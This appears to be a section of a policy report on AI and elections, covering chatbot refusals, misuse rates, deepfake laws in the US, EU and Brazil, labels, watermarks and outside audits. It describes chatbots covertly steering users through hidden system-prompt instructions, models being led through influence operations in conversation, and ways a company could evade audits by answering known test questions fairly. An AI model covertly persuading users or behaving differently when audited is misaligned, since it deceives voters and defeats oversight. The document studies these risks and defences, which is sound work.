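Refusals hinder deceptive campaigns more than they seem to. If a model won't run a campaign, the operators have to plan it, divide it into pieces and put the pieces together themselves, which is much of the labor that AI might otherwise save them. Someone who wants a single AI agent to do everything must tell it about the campaign's invented people and target audience, which gives it enough information to recognize the operation and refuse.

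Refusals should therefore work better against automated campaigns than against people who use a chatbot as an editor. Anthropic's test results are consistent with this. Its models refused nearly every task when asked to run an operation alone, but sometimes failed in conversations where a simulated person led them through one. These were different tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The pieces also leave a trail that investigators can follow, at least when the operator keeps to one company's models.

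### Persuasion that the rules allow

If a chatbot's maker permits campaigning, the chatbot has no reason to refuse a campaign's request for an honest argument. Rules against deception are not meant to stop honest arguments, however persuasive, and in the experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le the models almost never refused to make them.

A refusal can still restrict the means of persuasion. A model that won't invent facts has fewer arguments for a position the facts contradict, though this matters little on policies with good arguments on both sides.

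A campaign can get around OpenAI's ban on campaign messages at scale by switching to another company's model, but switching takes some time, and the ban gives OpenAI grounds to close an account when it notices a violation.

Changing a rule also changes how much abuse a company appears to have. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide that year, ranging from warnings to bans for repeat offenders. In the conversations Anthropic analyzed around the US election, most violations involved political campaigning. Anthropic now allows much of that campaigning, so a lower number of enforcement actions in 2026 would not show that people's behavior had improved.

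### A company that steers its own chatbot

Refusals protect against misuse by users but offer little protection against whoever writes the system prompt or trains the model. Velez and colleagues made their chatbot take sides on basic income with only a hidden instruction, using models they had not built. A company doing the same with its own product could also change the training, remove the safeguards and switch off the monitoring.

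Several companies have promised not to steer their users. OpenAI says it designs ChatGPT not to manipulate people or hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge them in a particular direction. Anthropic has published its method and data for testing even-handedness, so others can repeat the test. This is more useful than a promise, but when a test is public, the company knows which questions to get right, and a slant on other subjects could go unnoticed.

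A trained refusal might still make secret steering harder. If a model reliably declined to push its users toward a party without telling them, an executive could not change that with a quick edit to the system prompt. The company would have to retrain the model, which takes longer and involves more employees who might object or talk to the press. A model that refused a hidden instruction in front of a user could also expose it. None of the published tests of election refusals measures whether models refuse such instructions. They mostly cover requests from users. The obvious next test would put the improper request in the system prompt.

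### How rare are forbidden requests?

Anthropic analyzed 250,000 conversations in late September 2026 and found requests that broke its election rules in about one in 50,000 American conversations. Requests for advice on how to vote were about five times as common. After the midterms, Anthropic reported that misuse had remained rare.

Even if all 250,000 conversations were American, 0.002% of them is only five, so the true rate could easily be a third as high or more than twice as high. The rate may also have been higher near Election Day than in September, because the share of conversations about elections had risen roughly tenfold by then. If the same proportion of those conversations broke the rules as in September, forbidden requests would have reached about 0.02% of all conversations. But that proportion may well have fallen, because most of the additional users were probably looking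 for information.

A low rate can still mean many requests. At a rate of 0.002%, a chatbot with ten million conversations a day would get 200 forbidden requests a day, or about 6,000 a month. Most would probably have no effect, and the model would refuse many of them, so counting requests can overstate the harm.

The rate of such requests can also badly understate the harm, which depends on what happens after the conversation. Steve Kramer needed only one recording of a fake Biden to call thousands of voters. One request for such a recording in a log of a million conversations would make the rate 0.0001%. A thousand requests for insulting poems about a senator would make it a thousand times higher, even if they did less harm.

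The rate also leaves out anything the analysis fails to detect, such as the innocent-looking requests the Iranian operators made. Anthropic's figure covers only its consumer app. It also excludes image generation, where the Brennan Center found the weakest safeguards, because Claude doesn't generate images. No comparable public figure exists for the image generators.

Refusals may be one reason the rate is low. People who expect a chatbot to refuse may never ask, in which case the safeguard has worked. They may also go straight to a model that won't refuse, which moves the misuse to a place where nobody is counting it. Anthropic's data can't distinguish between these cases.

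## Do laws, labels, warnings and audits help?

Refusals do little against people who run their own models, or against a company that steers its own chatbot. Legislators, teachers and outside researchers can act without an AI company's cooperation, but each of their measures works against only some kinds of interference.

### American law

Bode and Groome note that the United States has no federal law on AI in elections. According to The American Prospect, there is little chance of one while the Trump administration opposes regulating AI. Older federal laws still apply. The FCC fined Steve Kramer for the fake Biden calls under a law against disguising the number a call comes from. That law would also have applied if a human impressionist had voiced the calls.

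In February 2024, weeks after those calls, the FCC also ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so that law's consent requirement covers them. The ruling is easier to enforce because it applies whatever the message is, so nobody has to decide whether a call is deceptive. But it also restricts a candidate using a copy of her own voice, and it doesn't cover recordings that people share online, as they did in Slovakia.

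More than two dozen states have passed laws on political deepfakes near an election, and most of these laws only require political actors to disclose that they used AI. The Republican committee's fake video of James Talarico already had a tiny label, so a law that accepts any label would have changed little. Disclosure laws also depend on knowing who made a video. A state can find and fine a campaign, but it can hardly fine the Russian group Storm-1516.

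Courts have blocked some of these laws. Montana's law required disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). A political committee called Accountability in State Government had altered photographs of candidates in its flyers, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, the state began to investigate, and the committee sued. Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that a federal judge ruled in September 2026 that Montana could not stop the committee from using such ads in that year's election.

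The judge found that Montana's law restricted speech because of its content and viewpoint, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Such a law must pass strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American free-speech law, which means it must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. The judge agreed that protecting elections is a compelling interest but found that the law was not narrow enough. A rule that covers only negative ads is especially vulnerable, because someone could alter a photograph to flatter a candidate without adding a disclaimer. The order is preliminary and protects only the committee and its treasurer, so Montana can still enforce the law against others.

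In August 2025, a federal judge struck down California's ban on deceptive election deepfakes for violating the First Amendment. He also struck down a state law that made large platforms remove or label them, because federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post. In January 2025, a judge refused to suspend Minnesota's deepfake law, but she didn't rule that the law was constitutional. She refused because one challenger made obvious parodies, which the law didn't cover, and the other had waited too long to ask for an urgent order.

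Opponents of these laws argue that the remedy for a false ad is a reply, and that a state with the power to punish misleading ads will use it against satire. Supporters can answer that a fake released two days before a vote leaves no time for a reply. Both arguments are strongest for videos of candidates, where people disagree about what is misleading. But in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. The legal case for banning calls like Kramer's is therefore much stronger than the case for banning videos like the one of Talarico.

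### The European Union and Brazil

The European Union regulates political ads separately from AI, and its ad rules apply whether or not an advertiser uses AI. Since 10 October 2025, every political ad has had to carry a clear label and show who paid for it, what it cost and which group it targets, as the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* explains. A pilot version of a public database of online political ads opened on 12 October 2026. Meta and Google stopped selling political ads in the EU when the rules took effect, so the rules also took a channel away from honest campaigns.

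The AI Act's transparency rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, and makers of image or text generators must add marks to the output that software can detect. People and organizations that use AI must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it or has editorial control, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The Iranian columns would probably have been exempt because the operators checked the text and editors accepted it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, Faegre Drinker (2026) reports.

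The Act also has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including those intended to influence an election or how people vote. The European Commission's *Recital 62* explains that tools voters never encounter directly, such as software for organizing a campaign, are exempt. The stricter rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

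The European Partnership for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems* (2026) argues that very few AI applications will fall into this category. The word "intended" is an obvious difficulty, because a campaign's persuasion chatbot fits the definition but a general-purpose chatbot probably doesn't, even if its answers change far more votes. A company that secretly slanted its chatbot would also not declare that intention.

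| Rule | Applies from | Interference it can reach | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling on AI voices | February 2024 | Robocalls in a cloned voice | Anything spread online |
| US state deepfake laws | Varies | Campaigns' unlabeled deepfakes | Anonymous and foreign makers |
| EU political advertising rules | 10 October 2025 | Ads with hidden sponsors | Chatbots |
| AI Act, disclosure | 2 August 2026 | Undisclosed chatbots and deepfakes | Chatbots that hide their purpose |
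| AI Act, machine-readable marks | 2 August 2026 (2 December for older systems) | Fakes made with tools that comply | Fakes made with altered open-weight models |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | 2 December 2027 | Systems built to influence votes | General-purpose chatbots |

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, which writes campaign rules as well as judging disputes, went further in 2024 by banning campaigns from using deepfakes to help or harm a candidate, even if the person shown agrees. Campaigns must label other AI-generated content. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose the candidacy or, after winning, the office. The 2024 rules also formed the basis for the court's 2026 rules. Such a ban would have covered the Talarico video whatever label it carried. But an American court would almost certainly reject it, and it is hard to enforce against people who can't be identified.

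### Labels on text and chatbots

Many of these rules rely on disclosure, but experiments have not found that labeling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert wrote it, and did not tell the rest who wrote it.

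The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by about 0.1 points compared with no label, and the confidence interval excludes a difference of more than two points in either direction. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it. But the word "expert" in the label may have made the AI sound more trustworthy, and the researchers had corrected the messages' factual errors. Labels might matter more for a careless message on a subject that divides the parties.

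*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested labels on a chatbot the week before the EU's rule took effect. The study randomly assigned 1,500 British adults to one of three versions of a conversation with the same chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign.

| What participants saw | Average shift on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
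| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The plain label added almost no information, because at least 98% of every group, including the unlabeled one, knew they had talked to an AI. The fuller disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. People who read this argued back more, thought worse of the campaign's methods, and favored stronger penalties for the campaign.

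A law requiring campaigns to disclose their chatbots' aims could therefore weaken open persuasion considerably, unlike a rule that only required them to disclose the use of AI. But because people react against a campaign that discloses its aims, campaigns have a reason to hide or soften the disclosure, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that it should be binding and open to audit. Participants had to complete two rounds of conversation, so the experiment can't show how many real voters would leave. Neither kind of label helps against a foreign operator who lies about who is writing.

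### Labels and hidden marks on images

A label on a fake video gives viewers more information than a label on an argument, because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it, while a fabricated confession is no evidence at all. Viewers who know a confession is fake should ignore it completely, but it still influences them.

For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a video in which an invented local official admitted to taking a bribe. In the second of their three experiments, 275 Americans watched a real version with an actor, a deepfake version, or a control version in which noise hid the confession. They rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The control group's average was −0.29.

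| Warning before the video | Guilt rating, deepfake | Guilt rating, real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The specific warning removed nearly two-thirds of the deepfake's influence, cutting the 2.43-point gap in ratings between the unlabeled deepfake and the control video by 1.52 points. The rest remained even though participants knew before watching that the video was fake. These figures are rough because each group had only about 40 people. The official was also fictional, so some participants may have treated the video as part of a story in which he really was guilty.

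As the right-hand column shows, reminding people that deepfakes exist made them less sure of a real confession, which helps politicians who dismiss genuine recordings as fake. A specific label avoids much of this problem, as long as nobody puts it on a real video.

*From AI labels to trust* found that a label made AI-generated videos seem less authentic but did not directly reduce people's trust in them or willingness to share them. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* tested a video of a supposed witness accusing someone of a crime, and found that a warning worked no better when combined with an attack on the speaker's credibility.

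Files can also carry marks that viewers can't see. One kind is a record attached to the file that shows which tool made it. Another is a watermark, a faint pattern in the image or sound that a detector can recognize. A mark helps a voter only if the tool adds it, it survives copying and editing, the platform checks for it, and the platform then shows a notice. If each step worked 80% of the time, viewers would see a notice on only 41% of fakes. If the notice then removed two-thirds of a fake's influence, as in the bribery experiment, the marks would reduce the fakes' total influence by about a quarter.

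Someone who plans to deceive voters can choose a tool that adds no hidden mark, and taking a screenshot removes any record attached to an image. Hidden marks are most useful when ordinary users share a convincing picture without meaning to deceive anyone, or when investigators want to trace a fake to its source.

Campaigns can also mark their own genuine recordings, which doesn't require the forger's cooperation. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told The American Prospect that they should, partly so that voters can tell what came from a campaign. But this would not authenticate a bystander's phone video, and the most damaging real recordings are often of that kind.

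### Warnings and perceived bias

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a very short warning meant to prepare people for persuasion before a conversation. Participants read that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue. The control group read no warning.

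Across two experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the first, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5. Some of the participants in the second also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no clear difference.

"Half" is approximate. The warnings reduced the change by about 2 points on average, which is only about a quarter of the 8.4-point average change without a warning. That fraction isn't exact either, because the two averages weight the studies differently, but it shows that the result depends on how one combines them. The reduction itself is well supported, and it fits the similar effect of disclosing a chatbot's purpose in the British experiment.

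General trust in AI fell by less than one point on a 100-point scale, a drop that could be due to chance. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether a warned person would still accept a correct answer from an honest chatbot.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) suggests a reason for concern. DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about a mistaken economic belief, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed it to argue truthfully for the view that most academic economists hold. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party, next to a picture of Sam Altman with a politician from the other party.

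This message cut the chatbot's effect by 28%, from 1.20 points to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 4. Without it, 34% of participants completely abandoned their mistaken belief, compared with 22% of those who read it. Participants who read the message stayed engaged, writing more and arguing harder, as people often do when defending their own side.

Distrust therefore makes people resist accurate arguments as well as misleading ones. A politician who calls chatbots biased may make supporters harder to manipulate but also harder to correct. A warning about selective evidence is more useful than an accusation of partisanship, because people then know what to check.

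Some warnings hardly change behavior. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels for a flattering AI on 2,610 participants. Labels that mentioned the flattery slightly reduced people's trust in the AI and their desire to use it, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. People who know that an AI flatters them may still not know which part of its advice to doubt.

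In the political experiments, people read the warning just before a conversation that was obviously about politics. Nobody has shown that it still works after a month, or after someone has seen it a hundred times. It would probably help least against hidden arguments like those in the study by Velez and colleagues. A warning also doesn't help voters recognize a false polling date unless they have the correct one.

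### Audits from outside

Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot writes. Outsiders can therefore look for it without seeing the system prompt. An auditor would send the chatbot the same questions every day for months, covering candidates, ballot measures and ordinary subjects such as household budgets. People or another AI model would then rate the answers without knowing their dates, so that suspecting a change could not bias the ratings.

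A chatbot often words its answer differently when someone repeats a question, so one odd answer proves little. The number of conversations an auditor needs depends on how often the bias appears. Suppose an ordinary chatbot brings up basic income in 0.5% of conversations, compared with 3.4% for the stealth chatbot. An auditor who knew to count mentions of basic income would need roughly 350 conversations from before the change and 350 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An auditor who didn't know the subject and checked 100 at once would need a stricter standard to avoid false alarms, and therefore about 840 conversations from each period, which a university could still afford.

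Stronger steering would leave more evidence. Audits therefore limit how much influence a company can gain secretly, even if they miss a very slight bias.

Auditors can detect a change in a chatbot's answers without knowing its cause, since news, search results and model updates all alter them. Testing several chatbots on the same day helps separate the effect of news from other causes. If favorable answers about a candidate rose from 50% to 62% on one chatbot but only from 50% to 53% on its rivals, the news would explain about three of the twelve points. The other nine could come from a secret instruction or an innocent update, and an auditor could not tell which without the company's help.

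Audits can also miss a bias altogether, for example when a chatbot tailors its answers to users it remembers. Answers can vary with language too. Bode and Groome report that the language of an election question affected whether Google showed an AI summary. A company could recognize an auditor's repeated questions and answer only those fairly. Conversations donated by volunteers can reveal some of these problems, but the volunteers may not be typical users, and two people rarely ask the same question.

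Private systems, such as a campaign's texting chatbot or an influence operation's own model, are even harder to audit. Auditors can't send questions to a system they don't know exists. They may see its posts or messages, but not the instructions behind them.

Regulators can demand more than outsiders can. Under the Council of the EU's (2026) text amending the AI Act, the EU's AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. The office can order these companies to give access to their systems, explain them and keep data. It can also inspect company offices and appoint independent auditors. An inspector could therefore find a hidden instruction that outside auditors had only suspected.

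But the AI Office can use these powers only to enforce the AI Act, which doesn't require chatbots to be politically balanced. The Act does ban manipulative techniques that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, but it is unclear whether slightly slanted answers about a candidate would qualify.
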